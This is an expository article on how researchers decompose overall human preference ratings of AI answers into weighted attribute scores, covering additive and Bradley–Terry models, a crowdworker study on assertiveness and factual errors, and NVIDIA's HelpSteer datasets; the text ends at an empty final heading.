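# Decomposing overall human preference judgments into scores for separate attributes

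## Overall verdicts, attribute scores and the additive model

People who compare answers from AI systems usually give one overall verdict, such as a score of four out of five or a preference for the left answer over the right one. This holistic judgment does not include their reasons. Someone who picks the left answer may have liked that it was correct, short, or confident in tone, or all of these in some proportion they could not state if asked.

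Researchers use statistics to try to recover the reasons behind a holistic judgment. They score each answer on several attributes, which are single named qualities such as correctness, verbosity, assertiveness or safety. Then they look for the weighted sum of those scores that best predicts the judgment. This is called an additive model, and the number that multiplies each score is that attribute's weight. The result is easy to read because it is just a list of attributes and their weights. The main worry is that a weighted sum has no term for interactions, which are cases where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another or on the prompt (the question or instruction that the user typed).

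### How people give overall verdicts, and who uses them

A holistic judgment is either a rating, where a person places one answer on a scale, or a pairwise vote, where a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The best-known source of pairwise votes is Arena, a public website called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena before January 2026. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor presses one of four buttons to say that the left answer is better, the right is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Arena's *FAQ* says that votes don't affect the rankings if the visitor already knows the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, announced the release of 100,000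 votes. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and over ten million users a month.

Public leaderboards, which buyers consult, use the verdicts to rank models, and developers use them as training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The team then trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to predict which output the labelers would prefer, and tuned the language model to earn high scores from it. The labelers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. LMArena told its users in 2025 that their votes had already changed how labs train models and which models they release.

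So whatever influences the verdicts also influences the models, which is the practical reason to find out what lies behind them. If voters reward length for its own sake, a lab that trains on their votes will get longer answers that aren't necessarily better. An overall ranking can also hide differences that a user would care about. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) ranked several older models on separate attributes of the explanations they gave for their answers. The attribute rankings mostly agreed with the overall one, but on one dataset GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the generally stronger GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy.

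Ratings and pairwise votes are not interchangeable, because people's standards can change while their comparisons stay stable. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in the meantime. The share of "both are bad" votes, which measure an answer against the voter's own standard, averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Because people became pickier, pooling ratings from different years mixes different standards, a problem that pairwise votes largely avoid.

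### Regressing ratings on attribute scores

For ratings, the usual tool is linear regression:

$$y_i = \alpha + w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots + w_K x_{iK} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the overall rating of answer $i$, and $x_{ik}$ is its score on attribute $k$. The score can come from a person, a language model or a program that counts words. There are $K$ attributes, and $w_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$. The intercept $\alpha$ is the predicted rating when every attribute score is zero, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ is the actual rating minus the predicted one. The regression finds the intercept and weights that minimize the sum of squared errors.

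If two answers differ by one point on attribute $k$ and match on every other scored attribute, the model predicts overall ratings that differ by $w_k$. The regression does not hold unscored attributes fixed. The meaning of a weight also depends on the size of a point. An early example is *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975), which describes how the engineering firm Woodward-Clyde Consultants wrote its corporate goals as a weighted sum of twelve attributes. Keeney found several faults in the firm's first attempt, including that the planning committee had chosen weights without considering the range of each attribute. Retained earnings had a weight of 0.12 over a range of 0 to 8% of fees; the same weight over a range of 0 to 80% would express a quite different priority. Likewise, a weight on length means little unless we know whether the unit is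 a word or a page, and how much the answers vary in length.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give reward designers' usual reasons for adding attribute scores, which are that people can interpret a sum and computers can fit one easily. They also repeat an older argument that a designer can put any curvature into the attributes themselves and keep the combination linear. These are reasons of convenience, and they don't show that people judge by adding.

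### Votes on pairs: the Bradley–Terry model

A vote has no number attached, so the regression has to predict a probability. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $u_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

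The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred approaches 100% as the gap between the scores grows. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

On a leaderboard, the items are the language models themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contrasts the method with averaging each model's win rate, which would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents. The same paper says the method assumes that pairings are chosen without bias and that a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the chess rating scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1, so a lead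 of 100 points gives a win rate of about 64%. That study counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both are bad" votes.

To explain votes by attributes, researchers make the items the two answers and write each answer's score as a weighted sum:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(b + w_1(x_{A1} - x_{B1}) + \dots + w_K(x_{AK} - x_{BK})\big)$$

Here $x_{Ak}$ and $x_{Bk}$ are the two answers' scores on attribute $k$, and $b$ accounts for any tendency to favour the answer in position A. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in attribute scores. A variant gives each language model its own score alongside the attribute terms, and Arena uses it to correct its rankings for style.

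The weights now act on odds. If attribute $k$ rises by one unit in answer A and nothing else changes, the odds that A wins are multiplied by $e^{w_k}$, the odds ratio. A weight of 0.7 gives an odds ratio of about 2, so a one-unit rise increases A's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, or from 80% to 89%. The second gain is smaller because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so the difference isn't evidence that the attributes interact.

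Anything the two answers share, such as the prompt and the voter's strictness, drops out of the difference between their scores. The prompt can therefore enter the model only by changing a weight, which a plain weighted sum does not allow.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this regression on a large scale, mostly with LLM judges (language models prompted to compare answers) in place of people. Each of 21 judges gave an overall verdict on 50,013 pairs of answers and separately compared the two answers on 87 attributes. The researchers then fitted 87 weights to each judge's verdicts. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two judges set aside for favouring answers in one position. Seven human raters, tested on 23 hand-picked cases, also agreed more often on attributes (92.3%) than on the winner (62.1%).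 The fitted weights differed between judges even when every judge's regression used the same attribute scores.

Judges that disagree on the overall verdict seem to differ in how they assess the attributes as well as in how they weight them. Among judges that picked different winners, agreement was only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer, both of which weigh heavily in the verdict. Cao and colleagues treat the weights as a description of a judge's behaviour and make no claim about its internal computation.

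### When a sum can represent preferences

Decision theorists worked out long ago when a sum is the right form. A value function over $K$ attributes is additively separable if one can write it as

$$v(x_1, \dots, x_K) = v_1(x_1) + \dots + v_K(x_K)$$

where each $v_k$ depends on attribute $k$ alone. The additive model is the special case in which every $v_k$ is a straight line, $w_k x_k$. The general form allows curves. Woodward-Clyde, for instance, valued the average number of degrees among its staff up to a peak and less beyond it, and readers may well feel the same about length. A curve like that is no obstacle to adding.

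What does stand in the way is a failure of preferential independence. Some attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if preferences over them do not change when one holds the rest at different fixed levels. The classic treatment is Keeney and Raiffa (2014), in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, a chapter of a book from 1976. The theorem that links this condition to sums goes back further, to Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper of 1960 in its original form. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the result: with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the others. (The theorem also needs some technical conditions, and with only two attributes it needs a further condition on tradeoffs.)

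This guarantees only that some sum puts the options in the right order. A regression on ratings also has to get the size of the gaps right. That requires what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a term for consumption. Tradeoffs between any two of these do not depend on the third, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that gives the right ranking. But better health is worth more to this person in a long life than in a short one. If an analyst asked which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person would answer 0.6, but the halfway point in the correct additive function is about 0.45.

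The same distinction applies to AI answers. Suppose good formatting adds two points to a correct answer and one point to a wrong one. The ratings show an interaction, but everyone still prefers the formatted version of either answer, and a different rating scale might remove the interaction. If formatting helped correct answers and hurt wrong ones, no change of scale could remove it. In the Bradley–Terry model, even the first kind of interaction can matter, because the model's probabilities depend on the size of the gap between two scores as well as on its sign.

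### An example with correctness and length

Suppose that raters give these average scores to four kinds of answer, each equally common:

| Answer | Overall score | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct and long | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong and short | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong and long | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Let $C$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $L$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The best additive fit is $1.5 + 2C + 0L$, which gives length no weight. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared distances of the four scores from their mean of 2.5 add up to 5, so the fit explains 80% of the variance.

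Length matters in every cell. It adds a point to a correct answer, perhaps because the extra text explains something, and takes a point from a wrong answer. The two effects cancel in the average, which is why the model gives length a zero. The model looks good, but a reader would naturally misread that zero as meaning that raters don't care about length.

Raters prefer the correct answer at either length, so correctness is preferentially independent of length here. Length is not preferentially independent of correctness, because the length raters prefer depends on whether the answer is correct. No additive function can reproduce this ordering, whatever scores it assigns to each attribute, because it would have to score "long" both higher and lower than "short".

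The weights also depend on the mix of answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, with the four scores unchanged and long and short answers still equally common, the weight of length rises from 0 to 0.8 and the share of variance explained rises to 85%. If only 10% are correct, the weight falls to −0.8. The raters' tastes are the same in every case. A similar effect may explain why Cao and colleagues found that verbosity was associated with preferred answers in one dataset and with rejected answers in another, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

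Adding a product term gives the formula $2 + C - L + 2CL$, which matches all four scores exactly. The coefficient of −1 on $L$ is the effect of length among wrong answers only, and the product term changes that effect to +1 among correct ones. Two attributes need only one product term, but the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* would need 3,741, one for each pair, which partly explains why researchers so often leave them out.

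The problem would be just as hard to see in pairwise votes. The four kinds of answer make six possible pairs. The additive fit predicts the winner in the four pairs where one answer is correct and the other wrong, but does no better than chance in the remaining two. If voters always choose the answer with the higher score and all six pairs are equally common, its accuracy is five in six. Giving length a weight in either direction makes the prediction right for one of the remaining two pairs and wrong for the other.

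### Terms for reading the results

A model with many weights can fit the quirks of its own data, so researchers set some judgments aside before fitting and measure held-out accuracy, the share of those judgments that the model predicts correctly. Cao and colleagues, for example, held out a quarter of their pairs when they fitted new weights to outside preference labels. Held-out accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, because if the longer answer wins 65% of the votes, a rule that always picks the longer answer already scores 65%.

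AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case (such as an answer that people approved) higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A confounder affects both an attribute score and the overall judgment, which distorts the attribute's estimated weight. For example, stronger language models may write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. If nobody scored the mistakes, the estimated weight for length will include some of the effect of accuracy.

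The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence the ratings of separate attributes. A rater who already likes an answer may rate it higher on both clarity and correctness. When the same person supplies both the attribute scores and the verdict, a model that predicts the verdict from the scores may therefore fit partly because the verdict influenced the scores.

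## Crowdworkers' error ratings and the effect of assertiveness

One precaution against the halo effect is to have one group of people score the attributes and a different group give the overall ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* to find out which faults lower an answer's overall rating and whether ordinary readers can spot those faults. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the error rates are out of date. The findings about human raters have held up better, though later work qualifies them.

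### Ten kinds of error and one overall rating

The prompts asked for product descriptions, answers to how-to questions and summaries of news articles. Four models generated outputs: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command. The human-written texts that came with the prompts were a fifth source, bringing the total to 900 outputs.

Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific and showed them two outputs at a time. One group marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. Another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and nobody could join both groups. Each output received four annotations for each task. The researchers averaged the overall ratings and took the most common answer for each error type. They collected 4,440 annotations in total, including quality checks.

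The people who marked errors also gave an overall rating afterwards. In almost every case, their ratings followed the errors more closely than those of the group that never saw the list of errors. Checking for the listed errors seems to have primed people to rate by them, which is a good reason to take overall ratings from a separate group.

### The weights, and why four of them are zero

To relate the ratings to the errors, the researchers used Lasso regression. This is linear regression with a charge for every weight. In its usual form it minimizes

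$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_{k} w_k x_{ik}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k} |w_k|$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs and $x_{ik}$ is 1 if raters marked error $k$ in output $i$ and 0 if they did not. The first part is the ordinary squared error. The second part grows with the size of the weights, at a rate $\lambda$ that the researchers set to 0.01. A weight stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to cover its charge, so Lasso drops the attributes that contribute little and shrinks the rest.

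The table shows the weights that Hosking and colleagues obtained. Each weight is the expected fall in the overall rating when that error is present. The share of outputs with each error is an average over the five sources.

| Error type | Fault in the output | Outputs marked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.95 |
| Formatting | Breaks the prompt's format or length requirements | 2.6% | 0.76 |
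| Relevance | Goes off topic | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| Repetition | Repeats itself | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Factuality | Gets a fact wrong | 6.0% | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresents information in the prompt | 5.7% | 0.21 |
| Contradiction | Contradicts itself | 1.6% | 0 |
| Fluency | Has grammar or spelling mistakes | 1.1% | 0 |
| Scope | Acts like a person or offers actions it cannot take | 0.7% | 0 |
| Harmfulness | Is unsafe or likely to offend | 0.3% | 0 |

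Six of the ten error types contributed to the overall score. A refusal lowered the score by almost a full point, nearly three times as much as a factual error. The researchers concluded that a single overall score is likely to hide failures of factuality and consistency.

It would be a mistake to read the four zeros as indifference. Suppose an error type occurs independently of the others, affects a share $p$ of the outputs and lowers the average rating by $d$ points. Lasso then gives it the weight

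$$w = \max\left(d - \frac{\lambda}{p(1-p)},\ 0\right)$$

and the deduction grows as the error becomes rarer. Raters found harmfulness in about 0.28% of outputs, the equivalent of two or three out of 900, for which the deduction is about 3.6 points. The average output scored 3.65 on a scale that starts at 1. Even if every harmful output had received the lowest possible rating, the fall of 2.65 points would have earned a weight of zero. (This assumes that the researchers' software used the formula above. Without the halving of the squared error, the deduction would be 1.8 points, which is still severe.) Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, gives the plain version of the point: the models were already fluent, and none of the prompts asked for anything unsafe.

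The evidence on contradiction is less clear. The paper describes the zero-weight errors as the rarest, each in under 1% of outputs, but its figures average 1.6% for contradiction, not far below the rate for refusal. The deduction at that rate is about 0.65 points. So raters may have minded contradictions somewhat, though probably less than refusals.

The same arithmetic supports the low rank of factuality. The Lasso penalty shrinks the weight for refusal by about half a point and the weight for factuality by less than 0.2, because annotators marked factual errors more often than refusals. Without the penalty, the weights would be roughly 1.5 points for a refusal and 0.5 for a factual error, so the penalty narrowed the gap between them.

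The researchers also refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different error type each time. Most weights barely changed. The exception was the weight on inconsistency, which rose from 0.21 to 0.48 when relevance was left out. Raters who think an answer strays from the prompt may well mark both errors. The regression then divides one effect between two weights, and the split depends on which error types are on the list.

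### Marking an answer down for the wrong fault

The researchers included some distractors among the pairs. A distractor was an output the same model had written for a different prompt, so a rater might see a product description under a request for a news summary. Raters gave the distractor the lower overall rating over 97% of the time, which shows that most of them were paying attention.

In these pairs, raters correctly marked the distractors, which answered the wrong prompt, as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request. They also correctly marked repetition, refusal and formatting errors about as often as in other answers. But they marked factual errors and self-contradiction more often in distractors, though neither depends on the prompt. Their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request and not to count correct but irrelevant information as a factual error.

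Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect from raters' first impressions. Some raters may instead have misunderstood "factuality". Either way, the factuality score measured something besides factual accuracy. Having one group mark errors and another give overall ratings does not entirely solve this problem, because both groups may form the same first impression of an answer, and it may influence both sets of judgments.

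Raters also disagreed more about factuality than about refusals. On 200 pairs with five extra annotations each, agreement was 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factuality, on a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Random disagreement in an attribute's scores usually pulls its weight toward zero, so part of the gap between refusal and factuality in the table may reflect how hard each is to detect rather than how much people care about it.

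### Making models sound more or less sure

Raters can recognize a refusal just by reading the response, but they have to look things up to find a factual error. Those who don't check must rely on something else, perhaps how confident the answer sounds. The second experiment tested this idea by adding hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for very simple or very complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction.

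The researchers added Llama 2 13B Chat to the four earlier models and removed the human-written texts. The five models produced 1,500 outputs, which received 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of annotators rated overall quality, marked seven of the ten error types, and scored assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5. Because the instructions might change the actual number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves.

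| Instruction | Overall rating | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.95 | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 3.75 | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 3.84 | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The error rates exclude refusals, while the overall ratings include them. Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did in every condition, and their rate for assertive outputs was less than a tenth of the researchers'. They also ranked the three conditions in the opposite order. The researchers marked the fewest factual errors in cautious outputs, probably because these were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers marked the most there. The gap was similar for inconsistency, which crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of assertive outputs and the researchers in 19.3%.

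Unlike assertiveness, complexity did not make crowdworkers miss more factual errors. They missed most of the errors in both simple and complex outputs, marking errors in 5.1% of the simple outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers marked them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

The researchers checked 300 outputs across five conditions, which leaves about 60 for each, and fewer once refusals are excluded. At that size, 12.5% is about six outputs and 24.6% about fourteen, too few to be sure that assertive instructions made the models less accurate. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is still large enough to show that crowdworkers missed many errors. The checkers also knew the hypothesis. Hosking concedes that they could make mistakes, but says that they had a stake in the study and took the time to check. The crowdworkers had less time. They earned £0.60 per pair checked, and the median pay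 of just over £13 an hour works out to under three minutes per pair, including any searches.

Across outputs, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which way the relationship with assertiveness runs. Assertive answers may be better, or people may perceive good answers as assertive. The question's wording adds to the doubt, because raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a good answer is naturally more persuasive.

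The hidden instructions don't settle the matter either, because they changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Under that instruction, when a user asked how to make sloe gin, the larger Command model said it knew little about it and outlined how to make ordinary gin. A reader who marks that answer down is objecting to the lack of a sloe gin recipe, not to the modest tone. The assertive instruction raised the overall rating by only 0.09 points.

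Training on such ratings may also make models more assertive. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### What a biased attribute score does to its weight

If assertiveness makes factual errors harder to notice and also goes with higher overall ratings, it confounds the weight on factuality. In an invented example, 100 answers are assertive and 100 are cautious, with 20 false answers in each group. People's overall ratings depend only on tone, with 4 for every assertive answer and 3 for every cautious one. Raters who look for factual errors catch 2 of the 20 false assertive answers and 12 of the 20 false cautious ones.

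The 14 answers marked as having a factual error average 3.14 overall, and the other 186 average 3.53. A regression on these marks gives factual errors a weight of 0.38, close to the real study's 0.35, even though nobody in the example cares about facts. If the fact-checking were perfect, the weight would be zero, because true and false answers have the same average overall score.

Adding assertiveness as an attribute would fix this example, because assertiveness would get a weight of 1 and factual errors a weight of 0. But this works only for confounders that researchers have thought of and measured, and the first study did not score assertiveness. It also would not correct the ratings of the 26 false answers that nobody marked. The problem is that one attribute is measured inaccurately, which is separate from any interaction between attributes in the verdicts. In this example, the verdicts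 are perfectly additive.

Tone can therefore inflate the weight on factuality while disagreement between raters shrinks it, and the published figure of 0.35 does not show which effect was larger. The figure describes how ratings differ when crowdworkers notice an error, or think they do. It does not measure how people would rate an answer they knew to be false, which matters more for training an accurate model.

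Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid annotators, giving them precise instructions and collecting several opinions per output. Hosking doubts that this would be enough, since there are probably other confounders and nobody could hope to find them all.

### Later work on confident answers

The hidden instructions had changed content along with tone. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this by editing only the words that express certainty, such as "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. Each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured scene, in a randomly assigned tone. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

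This is better evidence that tone itself makes readers less critical, though the effect is smaller than the table above might suggest. In this setting, tone changed the attribute score but made no significant difference to participants' overall opinion, meaning how far they agreed with the AI's judgment or said they would trust it. Moral judgments may be a special case, since readers can agree with a verdict for their own reasons.

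Evidence from ordinary conversations also suggests that people do not penalise caution itself. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated answers to their own prompts on a 100-point scale. They compared answers to the same prompt while holding other measured features fixed. A rise of one standard deviation in refusals and AI disclaimers was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower, while the same rise in cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points). The refusal penalty is consistent with the largest Lasso weight, and the result for caution suggests that refusals and unhelpful content explain much of the low rating of cautious answers in 2023. Chen and colleagues also found that people saw longer responses as more factual and informative, so length as well as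 tone affects perceived accuracy.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar pattern among evaluators who scored answers over three rounds. They took density and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible or relevant, and missed some factual errors.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not obviously remove the effect of assertiveness. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had LLM judges score hedged and confident versions of job interview answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave the hedged answers an average of 2.44 and the confident ones 3.74. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 2.25 for hedged answers and 2.80 for confident ones.

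Raters have some reason to trust confident answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and the degree of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, so a rater who relies on tone will do only slightly better than chance.

People do not always accept what a confident AI tells them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people trust overconfident models too much in other languages as well as English, but *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject confident judgments when the AI accuses someone.

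Hedges can also help people if they mark the AI's errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges to exactly the 36 turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, they hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

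## The HelpSteer datasets: five ratings and a preference for each pair

Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators mark errors and another give overall ratings. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer, a series of public datasets that began in 2023, the same annotators rated each answer's attributes and its overall quality. A reward model trained only on overall judgments may learn to score answers higher just for being long, and the researchers hoped that separate attribute ratings would prevent this.

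### Who rated the answers, and on what scales

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built the first dataset by having a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model write four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. They hired about 200 contractors in the United States through the data company Scale AI and first tested them on 35 sample answers. The dataset contains 37,120 answers, each rated by only one person.

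That left the ratings noisy. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) switched to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, with two answers to each, mostly from newer NVIDIA models. At least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other. Overall, they discarded about half of all annotations. The final dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

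Both datasets use the same five scales, each from 0 to 4.

| Rating | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Fully matches the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or ignores the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language that a child could follow | Language of an expert in the field |
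| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long, wordy or full of extra detail |

The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so it is the holistic judgment, and the other four ratings are the attributes. Correctness also covers completeness and whether the answer does what the prompt asked, so it overlaps with helpfulness by definition.

Annotators rated verbosity relative to the prompt, so two answers of equal length can get different scores. The verbosity score therefore includes an interaction between length and prompt, which a weighted sum of the attribute scores can use. One example in the guidelines asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Both get 4 for correctness.

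### How the attributes correlate with helpfulness

The agreement column in this table gives weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.79.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
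| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Wang and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression of helpfulness on the other four attributes in the first dataset. It explained 73.0% of the variance, and all four weights were statistically significant, though with 37,000 answers even a tiny effect can be significant. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three attributes together add about 0.3 percentage points.

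In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89% of the variance in helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more to raters once nearly all the answers were coherent. That may be right, but averaging several people's ratings also reduces noise, which raises the correlation even if raters' priorities haven't changed.

Coherence also had a lower correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, but its scores varied less, which lowers a correlation. They averaged 3.64 out of 4. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness divided by that of coherence gives the slope, which is the difference in helpfulness associated with one point of coherence. The slope was 0.81 in HelpSteer and 0.97 in HelpSteer2, ignoring the other attributes. Incoherence was rarer in HelpSteer2, but it seems to have lowered an answer's helpfulness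 rating at least as much.

Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity swayed the newer raters less, but there are at least two other explanations. HelpSteer2's answers were three times as long and averaged 2.0 for verbosity, the score for a length that suits the prompt. If raters dislike both terse and rambling answers, the correlation around that point will be close to zero however much they care about length. Another possible explanation is the choice of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer's validation data and almost none in HelpSteer2's. If the prompts that were easiest to answer well also invited longer answers, the older correlation for verbosity would partly reflect differences between prompts.

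### What a correlation of 0.94 does to the weights

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which answers people prefer, using both helpfulness and correctness ratings. The two rise and fall together, a condition called collinearity, so the data contain few cases that could separate their effects. With two predictors whose correlation is $r$, collinearity multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

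$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

For $r = 0.943$ this is 9.0, so the standard errors are three times what they would be with uncorrelated ratings, and the researcher would need nine times as many answers to get the same precision.

The combined effect of the two ratings is still easy to estimate, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from each. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the gap between an answer's helpfulness and correctness scores has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. If one model gives helpfulness a weight of 0.65 and correctness 0.80, and another swaps those weights, their scores for the same answer will typically differ by about 0.06 (apart from a constant). That is small compared with the standard deviation of each model's scores, which is about 1.8. Both models would rank almost every pair of answers the same way, but their weights would suggest opposite conclusions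 about whether people care more about helpfulness or correctness.

Some of this correlation could also be a halo effect, since the same person gave both ratings.

The helpfulness and correctness ratings are not interchangeable, though. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B to aim for chosen levels of each attribute, then repeated the training with one attribute left out. Without helpfulness, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 0.561 to 0.575, while the score for general chat quality fell from 7.54 to 7.17 out of 10. Without correctness, both scores fell, to 0.547 and 6.92. They evaluated each model only once, so the small differences could be noise.

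### Turning five predictions into one reward

The HelpSteer2 reward models predict all five ratings for an answer, but training a language model or ranking answers requires a single number. For the reward model built on Llama 3 70B, the sum was

$$0.65\,H + 0.80\,C + 0.45\,K + 0.55\,X - 0.40\,V$$

where $H$ is predicted helpfulness, $C$ correctness, $K$ coherence, $X$ complexity and $V$ verbosity. For the model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, the weights were 0.30, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. If we put the human ratings from the religious-comments example into the first formula, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence 6.7.

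The researchers chose these weights by searching, in steps of 0.01, for the ones that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The researchers did not fit the weights to the annotators' judgments, so the weights reflect what separates good from bad answers on RewardBench, given the errors in each model's predictions. For instance, verbosity has a negative weight even though HelpSteer2's annotators gave slightly higher helpfulness ratings to wordier answers. When Wang and colleagues used the 70B model's scores to train language models, they dropped complexity and verbosity from the sum.

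The exact weights matter little. For the 340B model, searching in steps of 0.1 instead of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and using only whole numbers lowered it by 0.2. Using helpfulness alone lowered it by 1.0. The weight on helpfulness is more than twice as large in one model as in the other, while the weight on correctness hardly differs. Collinearity could easily produce this pattern, although the two models also differ in other ways.

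### Ratings and direct preferences

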